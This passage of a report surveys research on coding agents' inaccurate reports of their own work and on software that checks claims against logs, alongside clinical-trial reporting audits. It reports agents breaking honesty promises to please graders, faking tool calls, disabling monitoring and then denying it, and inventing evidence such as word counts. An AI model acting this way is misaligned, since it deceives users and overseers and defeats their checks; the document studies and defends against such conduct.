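3. They gave every copy coding tasks in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

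| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and raised them nearly 70-fold for the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

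The researchers put the beliefs into documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that everyone else wanted the same. They also tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

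This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is less direct evidence about reports, because breaking a promise differs from misdescribing finished work. The honesty test also compared only two checkpoints of one model. In 14 coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, but the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

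Confident claims mislead some graders more easily than others. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to simulate the results of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to them. This raised its scores from an automated judge without making the simulation more accurate. They also cite an experiment in which a fixed, persuasive answer that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Empty boasting may therefore earn little reward. Exaggerated accounts of work that the agent partly did are harder to catch, and more common in real coding sessions.

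### Training tasks that are too easy

Even a perfect grader can fail to teach honest reporting if the model always finishes its training tasks. A model that has learned to finish the job would then behave the same as one that has learned to say the job is finished, so both would earn the same reward. The difference would appear only when users assign longer tasks and the agent stops early.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. That case shows that goal misgeneralisation happens, but it remains a hypothesis as an explanation for coding agents' reports. METR's finding about hard tasks fits this explanation and the other one equally well.

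Agents' reports may be inaccurate because graders can't compare them with the log, or because training includes too few tasks that agents are likely to leave unfinished. Developers don't yet know how much each contributes, so they have reason to give graders the log and to add such tasks. If training lacks these tasks, better graders won't help, because there will be no false claims to penalise.

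A grader can read every action in the log and still grade badly if it gives the whole run a single score. If the agent repairs the software but falsely reports that it tested the repair, a high score reinforces the false statement along with the repair. Agents may also try to deceive a grader that reads logs. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

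More capable models may do more of the work without reporting more accurately on what they leave undone. In OverclaimBench, the file-review test described earlier, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability within the Claude and GPT families on how often an incomplete review came with a misleading report. Each family included only three models, all from the same generation, so the result doesn't rule out improvement between generations.

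### When users challenge a claim

A user who doubts a report can simply object. Yang and colleagues traced what happened next in 286 cases from real coding sessions.

| Work after the report | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool calls. It excludes the gaps before the user's next message, so it doesn't measure how long the user spent testing the work or writing a complaint.

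Some of this activity simply corrected mistakes. One agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14, although it had added only 4. When the user asked how, the agent listed the folder, found 10 items and corrected the project's records. Other challenges uncovered unfinished work. For example, the agent that had pushed its changes to the wrong place needed several more steps to deliver them to the right pull request.

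Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. Excluding the initial challenges, the figure was still 31%. But the software was often still broken, so the false report may not have been the main cause.

Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the agent had admitted a mistake, so none of this shows how often agents do so. Dividing the 297 cases they kept by the 1,221 complaints wouldn't give an admission rate either, because they also excluded cases for other reasons, such as missing source material.

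Agents do not always correct a false report when they are questioned. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, 2025) describes how o3 invented actions, such as running code it had no tool to run, and defended them when questioned. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an agent removed a monitoring component from a program in October 2026 and then falsely told the user that it had not. The company has no "satisfying explanation" for this behaviour, according to the same article.

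An agent's denial is therefore weak evidence that its report was right. A challenge is most useful when the user can point to something specific the agent can investigate, such as a failed test.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

In response to o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This addresses both explanations, because the grader no longer favours apparent success and the training includes tasks where any claim of completion is false. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 described its actions more honestly, especially when a task was impossible or key tools were missing.

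Later models still often misreported incomplete work. Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench to test three GPT-5.6 models, all released after OpenAI introduced this training. The models left 219 of 300 reviews incomplete. They falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of those runs and misled the user in 93.6%, compared with 75% for the other nine models.

These figures don't show that the training failed. There was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison, and the misreporting might have been worse without it. The training tasks also differed from those in OverclaimBench. A missing tool is an obvious obstacle that a model can learn to report, but nothing in OverclaimBench prevented the agent from finishing, so to report honestly it had to admit that it had stopped by choice. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to admit that.

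Højmark and colleagues raise a more general concern about honesty training. A model that mainly optimises for its grader's approval may learn only that graders reward honesty in a particular setting. It would then pass tests of honesty by reporting accurately when there were signs of a check, but might behave differently elsewhere. They cite earlier research in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers therefore need to test reporting on kinds of work not used in training, preferably without obvious signs of a test.

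### Confessions

Another approach leaves the report alone and asks the model for a second account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model had answered, a system message told it to write a "confession" with three parts:

- the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
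- an assessment of whether it followed each one;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score didn't affect the reward for the answer. *Why we are excited about confessions*, a post by Barak, Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself, earn a reward for confessing, and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving.

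In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if to prove that it had complied. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had broken an instruction in a quarter of its answers, it would have failed to confess 17.6% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. More honesty would not help in those cases, because the model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed.

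The researchers also tested a grader that was easy to fool, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the weak model gave the answers higher scores while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every violation. According to OpenAI, this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a grader.

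That may not hold for more capable models. A critic in the online discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that confession training can work while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed, but argues that if a model confesses to nothing, or only to something trivial, verifying the confession is as hard as verifying the original work. The objection applies to omissions, because a judge needs the log to check an agent's claim that it skipped no files.

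Confessions also don't correct the original report. OpenAI notes that they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so they help a user only if someone passes the information on. The company called its experiment a proof of concept and had not yet trained confessions on a large scale.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a small set of weights that are trained to report honestly and stay switched off while the model does its main work. Training them therefore cannot change how the model performs the task, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else. The paper also describes two studies from 2025 in which honesty training carried over to other settings. In one, models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. In the other, Anthropic found that training a model to be more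 honest in ordinary chats could improve its reports about itself. These findings are encouraging, but it is easier to get a model to admit a hidden objective when asked than to get it to volunteer that 30 files remain unread.

### Asking for scope and evidence

Users who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, telling agents to report problems and not to guess helped considerably, although the agents still left at least a quarter of problems unreported. Asking agents to describe the scope of their work is not enough on its own. Smyth and colleagues did so in every OverclaimBench prompt, yet most incomplete reviews were still misleading. Because every prompt included the request, we can't tell whether it helped.

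A request for evidence is more specific. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything the agent has not verified. Put simply, they suggest asking:

| Claim in the report | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The work is complete | Which required parts and conditions did the agent check? |
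| The check found no problems | What does the full output show, including any warnings? |
| The fix is in place | Does the evidence concern the right file, version and destination? |
| This caused the fault | What rules out the other possible causes? |

A good report on the plugin that kept hanging would have said that the plugin started with a stand-in program, but that the agent had not tried the real one. This would have kept the useful result and told the user what to test. If the agent that reported "All clean" had quoted the line of output behind its claim, the user would have seen that the line did not support it.

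Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions. Agents may also supply convincing but false evidence, as in the letter with invented word counts. It would be safer for the surrounding software to copy the evidence from the log, since an agent could misquote it. Users would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Independent verification

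Checking the work before the agent reports can reveal a mistake in time to fix it, and a check by someone else can warn the user about an incorrect claim. The first check helps only if the agent acts on the result, and one agent in *AgentSWE* called its work validated despite very low scores.

Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system, had few false successes, but the customer's ability to check may not be the reason. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without such a customer.

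Adding more agents is not independent verification. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use helpers, more reviews were complete, but a larger share of the incomplete ones misled the user. The helpers were told to do part of the work, and nobody was assigned to compare the final report with what the helpers had read.

Medical journals' reporting rules have also had little effect when nobody enforced them. The journals in the COMPare audit were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guidelines but still published many misreported trials. Giving peer reviewers the registered outcomes brought no measurable improvement. Reviewers seemed to achieve more when their only task was to compare the manuscript with its registration.

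The comparison with medicine is limited because nobody knows how trial reporting in those journals would have looked without CONSORT, and because agents do respond to instructions, as Guo and colleagues found. The comparison still suggests that an honesty rule in an agent's prompt will achieve less than a check by someone who has the log and the job of reading it. Yang and colleagues propose an experiment in which a checker examines each report as the agent produces it and sends back any discrepancies before the agent continues. The experiment would measure whether agents then make more accurate claims, and how much time users lose to interruptions and false alarms.

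## How accurately can software compare claims with records?

In the best result so far, a program built on a 2026 language model found 87% of the unsupported claims in a sample of coding agents' reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported. Some older automated judges did little better than guessing. In medicine, language models have accurately compared different versions of a trial's registry entry. Comparing the entry with a journal article, as COMPare did by hand, is harder, and there is less evidence on how well software does it.

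### Comparing two versions of a registry entry

ClinicalTrials.gov stores outcomes in separate fields and archives every version of an entry, so software can easily find the texts to compare. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to compare each trial's entry at the start of the trial with its final entry. The model found changed primary outcomes in 11,078 (40.7%) of 27,227 trials of drugs regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, all registered in advance. The researchers also tested the model on 100 records that people had labelled.

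| Change to a primary outcome | Trials | F1 in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 3,850 (14.1%) | 0.88 |
| Removed | 3,123 (11.5%) | 0.81 |
| Substantially modified | 9,105 (33.4%) | 0.67 |

The model was least accurate on modifications, such as a new instrument or time frame, which were also the most common change. An F1 of 0.67 doesn't show whether the model flagged too many trials or too few. The true number of trials with a modification could be anywhere from about 4,600, if the model caught every one and its precision was about 0.5, to about 18,000, if all its flags were right and its recall was about 0.5. The 40.7% figure is therefore much less certain than the sample size suggests.

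The comparison also leaves out journal articles. It counts a change when investigators update their registry entry and then report the new outcome, but misses outcomes switched only in the article. Companies may update their entries more often, which might explain why Bulovic and colleagues found more changes in industry-funded trials than in others (47.7% against 32.9%), while audits of articles tended to find fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials.

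Ying, Vorland and colleagues, in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, split the same job into 16 small tasks. Their program identifies the elements of each outcome in both versions, such as the instrument and the time point, then matches the outcomes across versions and compares each pair element by element. It put every question to three OpenAI models and kept any answer that at least two returned. In preliminary results for 150 trials, the program was 99.8% accurate in matching outcomes and 87% to 95% accurate in detecting changes, depending on the element.

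Ying, Ninan and colleagues published the final results in July 2026 in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*. They reported that the program correctly matched 821 of 829 pairs (99.0%). It also found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared from the final entry and 422 of the 431 that were new. It detected whether a matched outcome had changed in any way with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.95.

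Those last two figures are less impressive than they look, because 689 of the 821 matched outcomes (84%) had changed. A program that flagged every outcome would have had perfect recall and a precision of 0.84. The reported figures imply that the tested program wrongly flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly a quarter. Many of the real changes were also harmless. Often the later entry only added whether the investigators would analyse the outcome as a number or as a category.

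In 95.0% of cases, two human raters agreed on whether an outcome had changed. They agreed on the type of change in individual elements in 80% to 96% of cases, and the program agreed with them on this in 88% to 97%, so it did about as well as a second person. However, the raters were evaluating the program's answers, which may have influenced their own judgments.

The program took about two minutes per trial, but a person took about 27 minutes to check its output. Verifying every answer therefore greatly reduces the time saved.

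The program can also find vague outcomes before a trial begins. It identified 91% of the incomplete outcome definitions in original registry entries, with a precision of 0.98. For example, one entry for a trial in ankylosing spondylitis (a disease that inflames the spine) listed "no radiographic progression" on a named scale as an outcome, and the program flagged that the entry gave no cut-off for progression. If a registry ran this check when an entry was submitted, investigators could fix the definition before they had any results. Such a check might have prevented COMPare's argument with *Annals of Internal Medicine* over the meaning of "glycaemic control".

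### Comparing a registry entry with an article

An article may mention an outcome in its methods, its tables or an appendix, often in different words. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, describe a free tool for this comparison, which works in four steps:

1. The software converts the registry entry and the article to plain text and removes the list of references.
2. The user chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcomes or the rules for excluding patients.
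3. The software splits both documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the chosen item, along with others that contain relevant keywords.
4. A language model reads these passages and chooses between "deviation", "no deviation" and "insufficient evidence".

The software shows the user the retrieved passages next to the verdict. It copies them directly from the documents, so the language model can't invent a quotation. By default, the model judges each item separately so that a mistake about one doesn't affect the next.

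Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial. The registered primary outcome is the average change in HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose, but the article reports the share of patients below 7%. RegCheck flags this as a deviation. It also flags the number of patients, although the article states that the trial stopped early with 212 of a planned 300. COMPare would have accepted a declared change, so anyone applying COMPare's rule has to remove such cases by hand.

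The invented investigators had also registered a secondary outcome, the change in body weight. RegCheck finds no passage about it in the article and returns "insufficient evidence", because the result might be in an appendix. This is sensible, but a person would still have to search for the missing outcome, and unreported secondary outcomes were among the most common problems COMPare found.

RegCheck has no formal accuracy figures yet. Cummins and colleagues write that it has done well in their informal tests and has caught deviations that members of their team had missed. They consider accuracy hard to measure because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation. They plan to test whether the tool agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with each other. They also intend to insert known discrepancies into artificial articles and count how many the tool finds.

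#### Deciding whether two outcomes are the same

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested one step of this process. They gave language models pairs of outcomes, one planned and one reported, that other researchers had already extracted from articles, and asked whether the two matched. A vote among three small models that can run on one graphics card performed best. On 2,496 pairs, its accuracy was 0.90 and its F1 for matching pairs was 0.78. Always answering "different" would have given an accuracy of 0.79.

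Other researchers had trained an older type of language model specifically for this task, and it had reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.90, though on data that included duplicates. Ajdovec and colleagues worked in 2024 and 2025 with models that were small even then, so their result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The labels are a more lasting problem, because experts can disagree about what counts as a match. The person who labelled the pairs counted "log HbA1c" and "glycaemic control" as a match. That is how COMPare had read the term, but the *Annals* editors disagreed. A program that did not match the two terms would be marked wrong, so part of its measured error would reflect this disagreement.

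#### Noticing what is missing

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models could judge whether 150 trial articles complied with each of 37 items in the CONSORT reporting guideline. The best model had an F1 of 0.89 for items that the articles had reported properly. For items that were missing or inadequate, no model scored above 0.385. For example, if an article didn't mention any changes to the trial's methods, the models tended to wrongly call that item "not applicable" instead of missing.

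The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier and did not see the articles' tables and figures, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even so, omissions are probably much easier to find when the software has a list of what should be there. GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.17 for missing and inadequate items in this test, but it was also one of the models behind the program that found 96% of the outcomes missing from final registry entries. That program had a list of planned outcomes and could look for each one, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

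### Checking coding agents' claims

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and their own classification of unsupported claims. FaithDetector receives a complete report and the preceding part of the session, but not any later objection from the user. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the conversation and the tool results, checking for the kinds of error in the classification, such as work credited to the wrong file or a partial check treated as proof. For each claim it gives a verdict, the evidence and a reason.

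For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and records but asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 decidable claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unsupported claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unsupported claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
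| F1 for unsupported claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for supported claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Based on the percentages, FaithDetector missed about 63 of the roughly 484 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 42 supported claims, while the plain prompt missed about 195 and wrongly flagged about 78. FaithDetector's lead in macro-F1 was 12.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

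FaithDetector's stricter checking caught the false claim of "infinite scroll" described earlier, while the plain prompt found no clear problem in that report. The same strictness caused one of its false alarms. An agent claimed that a standard installation command had created a file, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never looked for the file. The plain prompt accepted the claim, as the human annotators had.

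Some of FaithDetector's agreement with the labels could arise because the same research team devised the classification, labelled the claims and built the program. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the program may share errors. The classification and the test reports also come from the same collection of sessions, in which nearly all the agents were Claude models. FaithDetector might do worse on agents that make other kinds of mistakes, or in companies whose records look different.

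### Judges that did badly

Two earlier tests gave much worse results. Advani asked five language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) to decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and checked whether the models' scores separated false successes from real ones. He tried several kinds of prompt, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing) when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full description of what the agent was supposed to achieve.

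Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Among runs that had all failed, they rated a run that confidently claimed success as more successful than one that admitted failure in 70% to 82% of pairings. Hiding the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges, but only slightly, so its wording can't fully explain their errors.

Advani also tested the judges on AppWorld, the set of tasks in personal apps, where the best AUROC was 0.54. This result is much less informative because every run in that test had failed, and the question was whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" with full confidence every time and still had an AUROC of 0.5.

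#### Counting words

Simple classifiers did better on the customer-service runs. They count the words and word pairs in the agent's closing message, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and each prediction took about a millisecond.

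The classifiers might have learned only the phrases that Advani had used to label false successes. He checked this by removing the 30 most important words from those phrases, which barely changed the result. Training on the conversation without its closing message also worked almost as well.

But the classifiers recognise runs that resemble earlier false successes without verifying any claims, so they depend on each business's vocabulary. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to about 0.8. An agent could also learn to avoid the wording that the classifiers detect. In a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

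Advani reports that a classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13% when each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. The judge could have caught at most about 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of runs, even if every flag had been right. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and by that measure the classifier still had a clear lead, 0.83 to 0.64. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to decide what happened.

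#### A judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to judge claims from real coding sessions. Fixed rules settled the easier claims, and the model judged the rest using a list of actions from the session. Its verdicts agreed poorly with their hand coding of 99 claims, described earlier (kappa 0.185). The model accepted 67% of those claims, compared with 36% in the hand coding.

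Most of the judge's errors favoured the agent, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated its overall rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, as a lower bound and drew no conclusions from it. The same model passed their check of how well it extracted plans from agents' messages, with an F1 of 0.81. If they had tested only the extraction, they could have missed the model's poor performance as a judge.

### Why do the results disagree?

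| | FaithDetector | Advani's judges | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 |
| Question | Do the records support the claim? | Did the agent complete the task? | Does an action support the claim? |
| Evidence | Conversation and tool results | The run, with some parts hidden in some tests | List of actions |
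| Unclear cases | Excluded | Excluded | Forced into yes or no |
| Correct answer set by | One researcher, verified by another | Software that checked the final state, plus a phrase search | Hand coding without sight of the verdicts |

The strength of the model is probably an important reason. Even with the plain prompt, GPT-6 Astra had a macro-F1 of 0.80, whereas the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 work out to 0.56. Both models judged claims from SWE-chat, but Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the claims that the rules could not settle. Those were presumably harder, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference between the models.

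Guidance also seems to help, since FaithDetector did much better than a plain prompt with the same model. Yang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classification. FaithDetector also had instructions to go through the report claim by claim, which might account for some of the improvement. A checklist made little difference with Advani's older models.

Advani's judges did badly even though they could read the whole run, including the results of the agent's tool calls, so limited access to the log doesn't fully explain judges' errors. Access may have mattered more for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge, because a list of actions can show that an agent ran a command but not necessarily what the command returned.

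The studies also measured different things. An airline agent might change the wrong booking and describe the change accurately. The log would support its claim, but the task would have failed. Advani's judges had to work out the correct result to notice such a failure. Any errors in the benchmark's answers would also have lowered a correct judge's score.

Excluding undecidable claims made the task easier for FaithDetector. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made their task harder by dropping the "partly supported" code, which had covered most of their first judgements. Many of the later yes-or-no decisions must therefore have been close. A strict coder and a lenient judge would often disagree on such decisions, mostly with the judge accepting claims that the coder rejected, and the study found this pattern.

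Nobody has tested all three judges on the same claims, so the effect of each of these differences is unknown. Testing GPT-6 Astra on Advani's customer-service runs would be a good start. Until someone does, the poor results are evidence about models from 2024 and 2025, and the good result is evidence about decidable claims in coding sessions.

### Judges that can investigate

A judge that only reads the log can't check what the log doesn't contain. Newer programs can also run tests or inspect the computer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that extracts the claims from a finished run, works out what would have to be true for each one, and carries out the checks. On 445 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the program was more accurate than the best language model that only scored the runs. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a solution that broke a condition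 stated in the task. The program produced a working counterexample that readers can rerun.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a similar program for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other judges accepted the agent's claim that it had finished, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the machine's media library. In another task, the agent put items in a playback queue in the right order. The other judges marked this as a failure, and only the app's database showed that it had succeeded. These selected examples show that inspecting the machine can correct both mistaken passes and mistaken failures, but not how often it changes a verdict.

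### Tracing a claim to its evidence

Some tools help a person judge the claim instead of giving a verdict. LEDGER, the review tool by Kim and colleagues mentioned earlier, turns a session into a claim-to-evidence graph, which is a map of how the agent's claims, actions and files are connected. It has three layers:

- trace records, the individual messages, tool calls and results;
- evidence nodes, which group related records, such as a command and its output;
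- workflow nodes, which group these into phases, such as inspecting the data, carrying out the work or checking it.

Labelled links connect the nodes. A link may show, for instance, that an action produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim.

In one case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. Its first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library handles missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final status mentioned one passing run. The reviewer could see in the graph that the first run had covered the main behaviour and the later test had covered only the safeguard. Someone who read only the final status would not have known which test supported which part of the claim.

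Fixed rules build the bottom layer of the graph, so it is as reliable as the log. A language model builds the other two layers and the links, and it can group records wrongly or add false links. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to review. They present two case studies but don't measure how often the links are right or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. A plausible but wrong link could make a reviewer less careful.

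### Checks that need no judge

A fixed rule is enough to check some claims. If an agent reports that it sent an email, a program can search the log for the call that sends email. The search gives the same result every time, however confidently the agent words its report.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lists several questions that a program can settle in this way:

- Did the agent call a particular tool, and did the call succeed?
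- What exact instructions did it give the tool?
- Does a file exist, and does it contain a particular value?
- Is a required action missing?

In this design, a language model may flag an action as missing, but that does not count as proof, so the program searches the records itself. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate language model.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) adds protection against tampering. The software around the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. If an agent reports five search results and the receipt records three, the program detects the mismatch. It also detects claims that cite a call that never took place. It can list the calls that a report leaves out, but most of them would not interest the user.

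*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) applies such checks before the agent can declare a task complete. The agent must cite a receipt for every required result. The program checks that each receipt belongs to this task, that the call succeeded, and that it concerns the right item and date, then recalculates the reported value. If any check fails, the agent can't declare completion. The guarantee depends on someone listing the requirements correctly, which is difficult when the user's request is a single vague sentence.

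Records can also be missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes stating in advance which records each kind of claim needs, so that a program can withhold a verdict if any are missing. In a test on 1,392 existing records, the method reproduced the result of an earlier manual audit.

Simple rules need careful design. In the session where an agent wrote "All tests pass" without running any, the log was full of text searches through the test files. A rule that checked only for the word "test" would have accepted the claim, so the rule needs to check for a command that runs tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched a claim about a file to the first logged action involving that file, so a claim to have edited it could match an action that only read it. A rule can also check the order of actions. In the invented session about plain-text passwords, such a rule could detect that the agent changed a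 file after its last test run.

Rules would miss most of the false claims that users noticed in real coding sessions. They are best suited to catching wrong quantities, misdescribed actions and work credited to the wrong version, which made up about a tenth of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified. Most of the rest were overstated successes, such as the claim about the plugin that the agent had tested only with a stand-in program. A rule could confirm that the test ran and passed, but a person or a language model would have to recognise that the test was not enough to support the claim.

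## What would routine auditing at large scale require?

Fixed rules are fast enough to run on every session, but they miss most overstated successes. A language-model judge catches many more, though someone has to find out how often it is wrong. A routine audit can therefore have two stages:

- Software screens the reports. Rules check every session for things like missing actions and wrong counts. An automated judge then goes claim by claim through a random sample of reports, plus any reports that the rules flagged.
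- People code a random subsample of the judge's random sample, including reports in which the judge found nothing wrong.

Reports sent to the judge only because a rule flagged them help developers find and fix faults, but they don't belong in the estimated rate. The coders should also label reports without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the verdict, which pulls people's answers towards it.

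Psychiatric researchers use a similar design. In *Psychiatric morbidity among resident doctors in a tertiary hospital in Nigeria*, the doctors filled in a short questionnaire. The researcher then gave a full diagnostic interview to everyone whose answers suggested a disorder and to a random 10% of the others.

### Why checking only flagged reports cannot give a rate

Suppose the judge reviews 2,000 randomly chosen reports and flags at least one claim in 560 of them (28%). Coders check 200 of the flagged reports and find that 130 (65%) contain an unsupported claim. They can then estimate that 18.2% of all reports are flagged and contain an unsupported claim (0.28 × 0.65), but they don't know how many of the 72% that the judge passed also contain one. The true rate could be anywhere from 18.2%, if none of those do, to 90.2%, if all of them do.

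Suppose the coders also check 200 unflagged reports and find six affected (3%). The estimate becomes 0.28 × 0.65 + 0.72 × 0.03, or 20.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Coding 400 random reports without the judge would give a margin of 3.9 points, and matching the 2.8 would take about 800, so using the judge halves the hand coding in this example.

Doctors call the underlying problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Men usually have a biopsy only if their PSA is high, so doctors learn little about cancer in men whose PSA is low. The usual corrections work badly when researchers have found few missed cases, according to the study's full title. The invented audit has this weakness, since six affected reports out of 200 are compatible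 with a true share between about 1% and 6%.

Relying on automatic flags alone can badly mislead auditors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automatic quality gate that their company ran on test conversations with a food-ordering agent. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate had noted a possible bug in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. It rejected a conversation only if the agent crashed or failed one of a few fixed checks. Anyone setting up an audit should therefore plant some known errors and make sure that warnings reach a person.

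### What an alarm is worth

FaithDetector, the most accurate checker of agents' claims described earlier, has a sensitivity (or recall) of 0.870 and a specificity of 0.978. The chance that one of its alarms is right depends on how common unsupported claims are. For 10,000 claims:

| | 20% unsupported | 2% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 1,740 of 2,000 | 174 of 200 |
| Supported claims flagged | 176 of 8,000 | 216 of 9,800 |
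| Alarms that are right | 1,740 of 1,916 (91%) | 174 of 390 (45%) |

About nine in ten alarms are right in the first case and fewer than half in the second, although the checker is equally good in both. As agents improve, a larger share of alarms will be false, so people should look at the evidence before acting on an alarm.

False alarms also add up within a report. FaithDetector checked reports with about six decidable claims each. If its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of six supported claims is 1 − 0.978^6, or 12.5%. About one in eight reports would therefore be flagged even if the agent never made an unsupported claim. Auditors who publish a rate per report also need to measure the checker's errors per report.

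### Correcting the observed rate

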